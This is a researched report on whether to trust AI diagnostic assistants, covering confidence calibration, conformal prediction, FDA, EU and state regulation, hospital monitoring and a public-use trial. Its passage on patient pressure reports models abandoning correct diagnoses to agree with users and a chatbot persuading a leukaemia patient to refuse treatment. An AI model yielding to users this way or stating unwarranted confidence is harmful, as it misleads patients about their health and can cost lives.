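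A language model's stated confidence can be wrong because the model generates "90%" by the same process as the rest of the sentence, and nothing in that process forces the number to match how often the model is right. According to *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models typically rate their confidence between 80 and 100, often in multiples of five, possibly because they imitate how people write.

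Researchers can sometimes compare a model's stated confidence with the probability it assigned internally to its chosen answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on questions with the correct option removed. A small Llama model's stated confidence averaged 97%, while its internal probability averaged 28%. On ordinary questions, the small Mistral model's stated confidence was 98.7%, but it was right only half the time. GPT-5 shows that overconfidence is not inevitable. Its stated confidence on the same questions was 80.9%, and it got 82.8% right.

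AMIE's confidence was much less informative in medical interviews, which are harder than exam questions. AMIE gave a probability to each diagnosis on its working list. In an appendix to the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues compared the 55 conversations in which AMIE's first diagnosis proved correct with those in which it did not. In both groups, AMIE's confidence in its leading diagnosis tended to rise as the conversation went on. Accuracy also rose in the first group, but in the second it ended about where it started. The team found no significant difference in uncertainty between the groups.

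With 98 patients, the study could have missed a modest difference, and another AI program did the turn-by-turn scoring. But the result is a warning to any maker who plans to show patients such a number. AMIE's percentage would rise during a long and careful interview even when the extra questions had brought it no closer to the right diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues fairly point out that studies of doctors have also found confidence unrelated to accuracy, but that doesn't justify displaying the number.

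### A list with a chosen coverage rate

Conformal prediction replaces a single percentage with a list of possible conditions, whose length varies by patient. The maker chooses a coverage rate, such as 90%, and the method builds lists that include the true condition at least that often on average.

Suppose the maker has 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses, none of whom it used to train the tool. For each patient, the maker calculates a score by subtracting from 1 the probability that the tool gave to the true diagnosis, so a higher score means the tool did worse. It then finds the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.93, every future list will contain all conditions to which the tool gives a probability of at least 7%.

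For the woman with the swollen calf, the tool might give a 45% probability to a clot, 30% to a strained muscle, 15% to a burst cyst and 6% to cellulitis. Her list would contain the first three. A patient with a clearer story might get only one diagnosis, and a patient with a vague complaint might get six. The user can therefore get some idea of how uncertain the tool is from the length of the list.

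The method works even if the original percentages are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists. It requires new patients to resemble the calibration sample. Formally, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A maker who calibrates a tool on hospital patients and then offers it to anybody with a phone has probably broken this assumption. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic tumours, lists meant to contain the correct answer 95% of the time did so only about 85% of the time in a different group of patients.

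Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across patients. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes a patient whose list is {B, D} at 95% confidence and interprets this as a 95% probability that he has one of the two. The method doesn't support that interpretation, because 95% is the success rate over many patients and his own chance may be lower. Coverage can also fall below the target for a whole category of questions. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), three large models with a 90% target had coverage of 85%, 95% and 90% on diagnosis questions.

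One remedy is to calculate a separate cutoff for each diagnosis, as *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) does for Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. This requires enough confirmed cases of every condition, which are hard to get for rare ones. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested small calibration samples on images of colon tissue, with a 90% coverage target. With only ten calibration cases, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. With 200 cases, none did. The standard guarantee still holds with ten cases, but only on average over many calibrations, and a maker may calibrate its product only once.

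### Why a good tool sends people to the doctor for unlikely conditions

Even with a well-calibrated probability, a patient's best choice depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose that missing a dangerous condition is 50 times as bad as an unneeded visit, and let *p* be the probability that the patient has the condition. The expected harm is 50*p* if she stays at home and 1 − *p* if she goes, because the visit is unneeded only when she does not have the condition. Going is better when 1 − *p* is less than 50*p*, so when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%.

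If the woman had not flown, did not take the pill and had hurt her calf playing tennis, the tool might put the probability of a strain at 96% and of a clot at 4%. It should still advise her to have the leg examined today, because 4% is twice the threshold. Of every 51 people exactly at the threshold, 50 would not have a clot, but the advice would still have been reasonable for all of them.

A good tool will often recommend urgent care for a condition it rates as unlikely, so users have to read likelihood and urgency separately. Someone who sees "96% muscle strain" may stay at home, while someone who sees "get examined today" may conclude she probably has a clot. If her scan is clear, she may decide the tool was wrong and ignore it next time. The maker can reduce this confusion by displaying the two judgements separately and explaining why they differ, with a message such as "This is probably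 a strain, but a clot is possible and dangerous enough to check today."

General measures of uncertainty can miss such cases. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* describes a rule that passes a case to a clinician when the entropy is high, meaning that the probabilities are spread across several answers. A 96% to 4% split has low entropy, so such a rule could easily keep the woman's case from a doctor. A conformal list with a 7% cutoff would leave out the clot.

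Published calibration scores have a similar limitation because they usually cover only the tool's first answer, while the referral decision depends on small probabilities further down the list. If a tool gives a condition a 1% probability when the true figure is 4%, it will wrongly keep people at home, yet its expected calibration error on first answers could still be very low.

The figure of 50 is also a value judgement, which calibration can't settle. At a ratio of 20 to 1, the threshold rises to 1/21, or nearly 5%, and the woman with the tennis injury would stay at home. The maker can build in either ratio, but clinics have to handle the extra visits and patients have to live with the missed clots, so there is a good argument that the maker should not choose the ratio alone.

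### Design choices

A single answer is easier to read than a ranked list but, as AMIE's results showed, it can leave out the right condition. Some designs fix the length of the list in advance. The instructions for the diagnosis component of *MeDxAgent* (2026), a research system, require exactly three diagnoses with "calibrated" confidence scores and forbid answers such as "healthy". If there is too little information, the component must still give three, with low confidence. Asking a model for calibrated scores does not make them calibrated, and a healthy user of such a tool would always be given three diseases to worry about. Conformal lists have no fixed length, but *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that they often included unlikely classes.

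Asking for a missing fact is usually better than guessing. Makers need to build this step into the interview, as AMIE's makers did, because language models do not reliably respond to missing information. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) deleted key details from medical exam questions and, separately, added an option to decline to answer. Adding the option generally raised the models' uncertainty much more than deleting the details did.

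A tool can also decline to name a condition. In the invented table, a tool that named no condition whenever its confidence was 60% would avoid six wrong suggestions and lose four right ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on the harm each mistake would do. The tool would still have to tell the patient where to seek care.

Current models rarely decline to answer on their own. Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in 500 questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option in 19.2% of cases and the older GPT-4o in 38.2%. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence less often, in 18.6% of cases compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

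The wording of the option matters a good deal. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with complex real cases. GPT-5.2 rejected the wrong answers about half the time when it could choose "None of the Above", 25% of the time when the option was "I don't know", and 20% when it was "I need assistance". These tests are a little unfair to the models. The case descriptions still contained all their original information, so a model that had worked out the missing diagnosis could truthfully choose "None of the Above" but not the other two. Picking a wrong disease was still a mistake, and the results give makers a reason to test the exact wording their product uses to decline.

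Disclaimers are the weakest of these choices. AMIE presented its diagnoses as possibilities to discuss with a clinician, which was accurate and probably sensible, since the patients already had appointments. But a disclaimer that never varies, like the tool that always reports "60%", doesn't show which diagnoses are more reliable.

The maker also has to stop users from talking the tool into a diagnosis. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 his chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. He refused the treatment until it was too late, and died of the cancer.

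Manoranjan and colleagues tested nine models on 1,391 cases. Each model read the symptoms and listed five diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms. On average, the models moved the patient's diagnosis to the top of their list in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative to the right one. The rate for plausible alternatives was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the models available to free users of the two most popular chatbots. Claude never adopted a made-up disease, while one open model did so half the time.

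Models can change a diagnosis under pressure without adopting the patient's suggestion. When the patient proposed a plausible alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its first diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, mostly to a third condition. Some of these changes may have been improvements, because many of the cases were difficult and the first answer could have been wrong. But the model had received no new evidence, and it is hard for a patient to judge how much to trust a diagnosis that changes when she questions it. Training can help, as a medical version of Google's Gemma changed its answer in 48.3% of these conversations, compared with 79.2% for the ordinary version.

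### The maker's commercial interest

One objection is that makers profit from products that sound confident. A tool that often says "I don't know" or sends people to a doctor for a probable muscle strain may lose customers to one that gives a firm answer. The way developers train language models provides some evidence of this incentive. Manoranjan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the automated scorers developers build from people's preferences reward agreement with the user. If users like agreement and the maker trains for what users like, the tool can mislead them without anyone at the company intending it.

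Defenders of the maker's role reply that published testing can keep makers honest. Google employees helped publish the finding that AMIE's confidence did not track its accuracy, although it reflected poorly on their company's system. Outsiders can also test commercial models without the maker's permission, as Boie and colleagues did. A company with a well-calibrated product can then advertise its results, and hospitals can compare tools when choosing between them.

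This reply is reasonable for makers that publish and for properties that outsiders can test. But AMIE was a research system, and Google has not released its code or the specific instructions behind it. Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not compare GPT-5's stated confidence with its internal probabilities, because OpenAI does not make those available. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration. Most of the tests above used exam questions with known answers, not patients. A maker that measures its product's calibration on real patients and dislikes the result can keep it private unless somebody has the power to demand it.

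## The view that regulators and health organisations should set the conditions

Some people would base trust in diagnostic assistants on the powers of regulators and hospitals. Regulators can demand test results that a maker would rather keep private, and hospitals can refuse to buy a tool without those results. People who hold this view want independent experts to test a tool before anyone relies on it, hospitals to test it again where they use it, and an agency to collect reports of harm.

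Trust in medicines already works this way. If a scan confirms a clot in the woman's swollen calf, she will probably take a blood thinner. She can't judge whether it works, and her doctor has never run a trial of it. Both can sensibly trust it because a regulator reviewed the trials and doctors report unexpected bleeding to an agency that can change the label or withdraw the drug.

Some faults are also impossible for any one doctor to detect. Suppose a clinic sees ten patients with clots a year, and its assistant misses an average of one in ten before an update and two in ten after it. Even before the update, the clinic would have two or more misses in about 26% of years by chance, so two misses in a year would prove little. If 100 such clinics pooled their records, they would expect the update to raise the yearly number of misses from 100 to 200, an increase far too large for chance to explain.

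A doctor can learn from a tool's approval how much trust it deserves overall, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. A regulator can help a little by approving the tool only for uses in which it performs well, such as assessing rashes but not chest pain.

### Which tools the FDA checks

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some software for professionals out of that definition. The agency explains how it reads the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

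1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on it when making a decision about an individual patient.

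Suppose the woman's doctor types in the swelling, the flight and the pill, and the software returns a ranked list of four conditions. These inputs alone don't make the software a medical device. If the doctor also uploads a phone photo of the calf for the software to analyse, that function becomes a device, because the FDA treats any picture as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. A function that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is also a device, because the FDA counts the stream as a pattern, while it counts a single blood glucose result as medical information.

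The recommendation has to inform the doctor's judgement without replacing it. A ranked list does this, but a single specific diagnosis normally doesn't. However, the FDA now says it will not enforce its device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. One of its examples is a differential diagnosis that contains a single condition because the alternatives are "highly improbable". This concession is risky. For the woman who hurt her calf playing tennis, the maker might regard a 4% chance of a clot as highly improbable and show only the strain, so the doctor would not be reminded to check for the more dangerous condition.

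The FDA addresses overreliance mainly through the requirement that the doctor can review the basis of the advice. It recommends that makers state whom the tool is for and what information it uses, and describe in plain language how they developed it, on what data, and how well it did in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should also point out missing or unexpected information. In one of the agency's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram learned from 100,000 cases but still counts as a device, because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, what the data contained or the main reasons for each recommendation.

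Software for urgent decisions also fails this requirement because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything and automation bias gets worse under time pressure. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore counts as a device.

But the requirement concerns what the maker intends and provides, so a tool can meet it even if doctors never review anything. A clinic whose doctors accept every suggestion within five seconds may be using exempt software. The FDA does not review such software before sale, so the law relies on the doctor's judgement instead of a regulator's test. This should trouble anyone who favours regulation, because busy doctors can't test tools themselves.

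The exemption does not cover patient-facing software because the statute limits it to recommendations made to a health care professional. The FDA says that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. This fits the logic of the exemption, since a patient at home has no professional to review the advice. The maker of a commercial version of g-AMIE could argue that listing diagnoses was an exempt function if only a doctor received the list, but not if the tool showed it directly to patients, as AMIE did in Boston. Not every patient-facing tool goes through FDA review, however, because under other policies the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software.

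### What changed in 2026

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Critics of the 2022 version included the current chairman of the Senate health committee. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics thought that version imposed conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute.

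Previously, time pressure could disqualify software from counting as a source of recommendations. The agency now treats it as a factor in deciding whether the doctor can review the basis of the advice. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) notes that the agency also relaxed its requirements for makers to explain how their software works.

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's revisions matter. The title of Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them "incremental", while Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) describes a "significant shift" in the FDA's approach to digital health. The change is probably small for tools that give doctors a ranked list of conditions, but it is larger for tools that give one answer. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA made the revisions without asking for public comment,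 which is unusual for changes of this size.

In August 2026, the FDA then published a discussion paper on generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots, titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It has not altered the January rules. The FDA says on its website that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change.

### The European rules

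The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption for software whose advice a doctor can review. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, whether the user is a doctor or a patient. Rule 11 of the regulation then classes software that informs diagnostic decisions by the harm a wrong decision could do:

- class IIa is the default
- class IIb applies if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery
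- class III applies if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration

A missed clot can kill, so the rule, read literally, would put any assistant that covers leg pain in class III. Under EU guidance, the class also depends on how strongly the information influences the decision, so a tool can fall into a lower class. In all three classes, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. A list-making tool for doctors that is exempt from FDA review would therefore normally need an outside assessment in Europe.

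The EU's AI Act classes AI medical devices that need such an assessment as high-risk and sets further duties for them. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. Makers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

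Being able to disregard the output is a modest safeguard. Every reviewing doctor in the g-AMIE trial could do so, yet their edits seldom improved the diagnosis. Article 26 may matter more in practice, because it requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gives a doctor two minutes per transcript would struggle to argue that it had supported her.

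These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028. A separate list of high-risk uses, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients, has a postponed date of 2 December 2027. The duties for medical devices could also change before August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving these devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

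### State laws on disclosure and false doctors

American states have focused on what clinics and companies tell patients. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must state in each message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The law exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed.

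A Californian clinic using g-AMIE would therefore not need to mention AI in a message that a doctor had approved. This makes sense if approval makes the message the doctor's own, but raters in the trial often thought that the reviewing doctor had not edited the patient's message properly. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have doctors approve messages quickly, because even a brief review removes the need for a notice.

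Texas's 2025 law on electronic health records has no such exemption. A practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must both review the records it creates and tell patients about the AI. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care by the date of the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

Disclosure alone does little to help patients judge how much to trust a particular piece of advice, because the notice, like any standing disclaimer, is always the same. The notice may prompt a patient to ask whether her doctor agrees with the advice, which is useful if she can reach the doctor.

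California's AB 489, also in force since January 2026, targets a more specific deception by barring the makers and operators of AI systems from using titles, letters or phrases that imply the system holds a health care licence or that a licensed person is giving its advice. State licensing boards can enforce it. Boards in other states are also testing powers they already had. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes a complaint that Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed in May 2026 as part of the first action of its kind by a state medical board. The firm finds that states are willing to let AI support care, and in some cases deliver it, but expect licensed humans to remain accountable.

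### What a hospital would have to do

A regulator can't know whether a tool will work with a particular hospital's patients, staff and record system. On this view, the hospital should first run the assistant without showing its suggestions to the treating doctors, and compare those suggestions with patients' final diagnoses. The test has to be reasonably large. If the correct condition is among the first three suggestions for 75% of 200 patients, the margin of error is about six percentage points. With 50 patients it is about twelve, so the hospital could not confidently distinguish a good tool from a mediocre one.

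The results can also improve training. Doctors who learn that the assistant often misses clots in patients with a recent sports injury know when to doubt it. A general warning about AI can't make their trust that specific. Doctors also need time to act on their doubt, which they won't have if managers fill every minute the software saves with extra appointments.

Once the assistant is in use, the hospital should track how often doctors reject its suggestions. A fall from 15% to 5% could mean that the assistant has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it. The hospital can find out which by having other clinicians examine a sample of the accepted suggestions.

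Suppose doctors override 50 of 1,000 suggestions. The hospital samples 100 of the other 950 and finds that eight were wrong. At that rate, doctors accepted about 76 wrong suggestions, none of which the override count includes. Some missed diagnoses are discovered only when a patient returns or another hospital treats her, so the reviewers also need follow-up records.

This monitoring is a lot of work, and people disagree about who should do it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres like her own scrutinise AI tools closely. She thinks vendors are responsible for making sure their products keep working, but in her experience "that's not always happening". MedTech Dive also reported that when the FDA asked for comments on measuring how AI devices perform in practice, patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups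 wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted no new requirements. A three-doctor practice could not do most of this monitoring alone, so without shared testing it would have to depend on the vendor.

### A chatbot that says it does not diagnose

General-purpose chatbots are the hardest case for this view. Suppose the woman with the swollen calf asks one what is wrong. Under its terms of use, it does not provide diagnosis, but it tells her she probably has a strained muscle and should rest.

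If a company sold a symptom checker that gave the same answer, the FDA could treat it as a device, but the chatbot's company can reply that it never intended its product for diagnosis. Device law in the United States and the EU depends heavily on intended purpose, which regulators infer largely from labels, instructions and advertising. Commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticises the FDA's August discussion paper for not clarifying which generative AI functions count as devices.

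The state laws don't fill this gap. AB 3030 applies to health care providers, and the chatbot's company isn't one. AB 489 would stop the chatbot from presenting itself as a doctor, but the chatbot could still tell her that she has a muscle strain. So the tool that patients are most likely to use without a doctor can also be the one whose diagnostic suggestions get the least outside checking.

The present line has a reasonable defence. People also look up symptoms in books and search engines, and a regulator could hardly approve every question people might ask a general chatbot. A company that feared device rules might make its chatbot refuse all medical questions, including those from a woman who needs to know that a swollen calf can be an emergency.

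But a book doesn't interview her or apply its contents to her case. A disclaimer is also weak evidence of how a company expects people to use its product if the product routinely answers symptom questions. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. Regulators could base the rules on what a chatbot does. If it regularly suggests what condition a user may have, the company would have to publish results from testing it on common and dangerous symptoms, but wouldn't need advance approval for every possible conversation. Supporters of regulation need a rule like this, because otherwise their safeguards apply mainly to companies that admit to offering medical advice.

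### Slow approval and changing models

Critics object that approval takes years, while AI models change within months. The FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by the time it published its discussion paper, but none that used generative AI. Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later. A maker may have replaced a version of its assistant by the time a regulator approves it, much as AMIE's team changed models during the Boston study.

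Delay can also harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly designed framework could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber, a business federation that represents device makers, has an interest in lighter rules, but the warning is fair. If approval keeps specialised assistants off the market, some patients will use an unapproved general chatbot instead.

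Supporters of regulation answer that approval can be the start of supervision. The FDA's discussion paper explores assessing generative AI somewhat as medical authorities assess doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages, in which the maker would first test the device's knowledge, safety and communication outside the clinic, then confirm that it works under realistic conditions. The second stage could range from running the device on past patients' records to a randomised trial.

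*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, lists options for checking a device after release, including repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for gradual changes in performance. The FDA already lets makers of AI devices agree a change control plan in advance, which sets out what they may alter and how they will test it. Under such a plan, an assistant that had found the right condition in 450 of 500 test cases would have to reach an agreed score again after each update. The plan should set separate thresholds for dangerous conditions, because an update that diagnosed colds better but missed more blood clots could otherwise still reach the agreed score.

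The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards were stronger. It is testing a similar approach in a pilot programme called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use.

How well this exchange protects patients depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. In the example of the 100 clinics, a yearly report would arrive after about 100 extra missed clots. Monthly reports would show misses rising from about eight a month to 17, and an agency could notice within a month or two. But the agency would still have to know which patients had clots, and often nobody finds this out for people who consult a chatbot at home.

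Monitoring also has to cover changes the maker did not plan. Many assistants run on another company's language model, and that company may update it. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, which device makers could cite. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe. A maker can do this only if it knows when the underlying model changes, so it needs either a contract that guarantees notice or technical control over which version it uses.

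Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report on their own devices. That would bring back the conflict of interest that led people to want a regulator. Independent review of sampled conversations would reduce it, but the FDA says its paper does not address whether the agency already has legal authority for the approaches discussed. A draft bill released by Senator Bill Cassidy would give the FDA new authority to evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). The draft is open for comment until 1 December 2026.

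## The view that patients should be free to use the tools without a doctor, and what happens when they do

Whatever Congress decides, people already ask chatbots about their symptoms without a doctor. Some people think patients should be as free to do this as to look up their symptoms in a book. Their practical claim is that a chatbot is better than what many patients would otherwise use, which doesn't require it to be as good as a doctor. Researchers have tested this claim directly.

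### The case for access

KFF (2026) polled 1,343 American adults in late February and early March. In the previous year, 29% had asked an AI tool about their physical health and 16% about their mental health. About one in six had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor about a physical problem.

Among people who had used AI for health information, 65% said a major reason was wanting quick advice. Being unable to afford a health care provider was a major reason for 19%, and having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment was one for 18% of all users and 38% of those under 30. A rule that a doctor must approve every answer would do little for people who asked a chatbot partly because they lacked a doctor.

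The decision to seek care also comes before any doctor can supervise it. The woman with the swollen calf has to decide whether to call the clinic, and without a chatbot she would rely on her memory, a relative or a search engine. In KFF's poll, 41% of users said a major reason they used AI was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

Compulsory review also takes a lot of doctors' time. At the pace of the g-AMIE trial, a doctor could review about 50 cases in the time it takes to do 30 consultations, and fewer if some patients needed a follow-up. Supporters of access can reasonably object to making patients wait for a review that seldom improved the diagnosis in that trial, even if it helped with factual errors and follow-up.

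The last argument for letting patients use the tools alone is that adults are already free to refuse treatment or ignore their doctors, so it seems odd to forbid them to read a list of possible diagnoses. This is a strong argument against punishing or blocking patients, but it doesn't cover a parent who types in a child's symptoms. It also doesn't address what companies may sell, so someone can accept it and still want a company to publish how often its tool is wrong, because patients need that information to choose well.

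Public opinion does not clearly favour either side. In a January 2026 SSRS poll of 1,007 adults for Ohio State University's Wexner Medical Center, 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. But people may dislike a clinic using AI on them and still consult a chatbot themselves. In KFF's poll, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. This gap doesn't show whether using a chatbot creates trust, because people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them.

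The polls also do not show how the advice turned out. About 12% of American adults asked AI about their physical health and did not follow up with a professional. Some will have had colds and saved a doctor's time, but others may have needed care.

### What Utah allows

Supporters of access can point to Utah, where an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. Fortune (2026) describes the programme, which began in December 2025, as the first in the United States to give an AI clinical authority without human oversight. State officials hope to cut costs, prevent lapses in medication and reduce doctors' workloads, particularly in rural areas. The system checks the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and sends approved renewals to a pharmacy. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's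 *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the system as working "with physician oversight" and within strict limits, so "without human oversight" is too strong. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, a doctor must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. After that, doctors check a random sample of about 10%. Stanford Law School gives the threshold as the first 250 patients.

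If the doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the same rule of thumb used for the Boston study. Checking a 10% sample after that would miss about nine in ten wrong renewals, though it could reveal a pattern of errors. Sampling therefore protects later patients more than the patient whose renewal is wrong.

The programme is also a narrow precedent because it covers renewals but not first prescriptions, as Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* points out. A clinician has already seen the patient, made a diagnosis and chosen the drug. Utah has accepted that a doctor need not approve every routine decision, but the programme does not allow software to diagnose the problem with the woman's calf.

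### A direct test with 1,298 people

The best evidence on what happens when people use chatbots without a doctor is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. Each participant received one or two scenarios and had to imagine being the patient at home.

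Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that influenced their choice. The three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that would count as relevant.

The researchers assigned people at random to four groups. Three groups each had to consult a different language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios to see how well it did without a human user.

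| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer named a relevant condition | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the best course of action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

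On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the best course of action in 56.3%. Their triage advice was much weaker than their diagnoses even without a user involved.

No chatbot group did significantly better or worse than the control group at deciding where to seek care. Across all four groups, participants chose the best course of action in about 43% of cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and each group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

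The chatbot users were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, though the paper's summary describes them as "no better". The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's answers would have.

### Where the right answer was lost

The table shows two places where the models' knowledge failed to reach the patient. On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 percentage points when participants, rather than the researchers, described the scenario. The larger drop, at least another 34 points, came between the conversation and the participant's final answer, after the model had named a relevant condition.

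The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so the participants' own judgement added very little. They resembled User C in the earlier example, who followed right and wrong suggestions equally often.

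Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), reprinted from *The New York Times*, describes a participant whose scenario was about gallstones. This person mentioned severe stomach pains but not their location or frequency, and the model suggested indigestion.

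In the most alarming example, two participants had the same scenario, bleeding around the brain. One told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and it suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. The other added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o said to go to an emergency room. Andrew Bean told the newspaper that very small changes in wording make very big differences.

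The word "suddenly" mattered because sudden onset is one of the main signs of such a bleed, so GPT-4o was right to react to it. Its mistake with the first participant was to suggest a migraine without asking how the headache had started. A patient is unlikely to know that this detail matters, but a doctor would ask about it.

The models made other errors too. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. Another recommended an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Some participants steered the conversation back after such mistakes. But when the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, two seemed to have treated the chatbot like a person. One of them said it "seemed pretty confident".

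### What the experiment can and can't show

The participants were paid £2.25 to work from a script and were not ill themselves. Someone in real pain may describe it more fully, or may be too frightened to think clearly. The scenarios also covered common conditions, whose symptoms people may already know, so a chatbot might have a larger advantage over a web search when the condition is rare.

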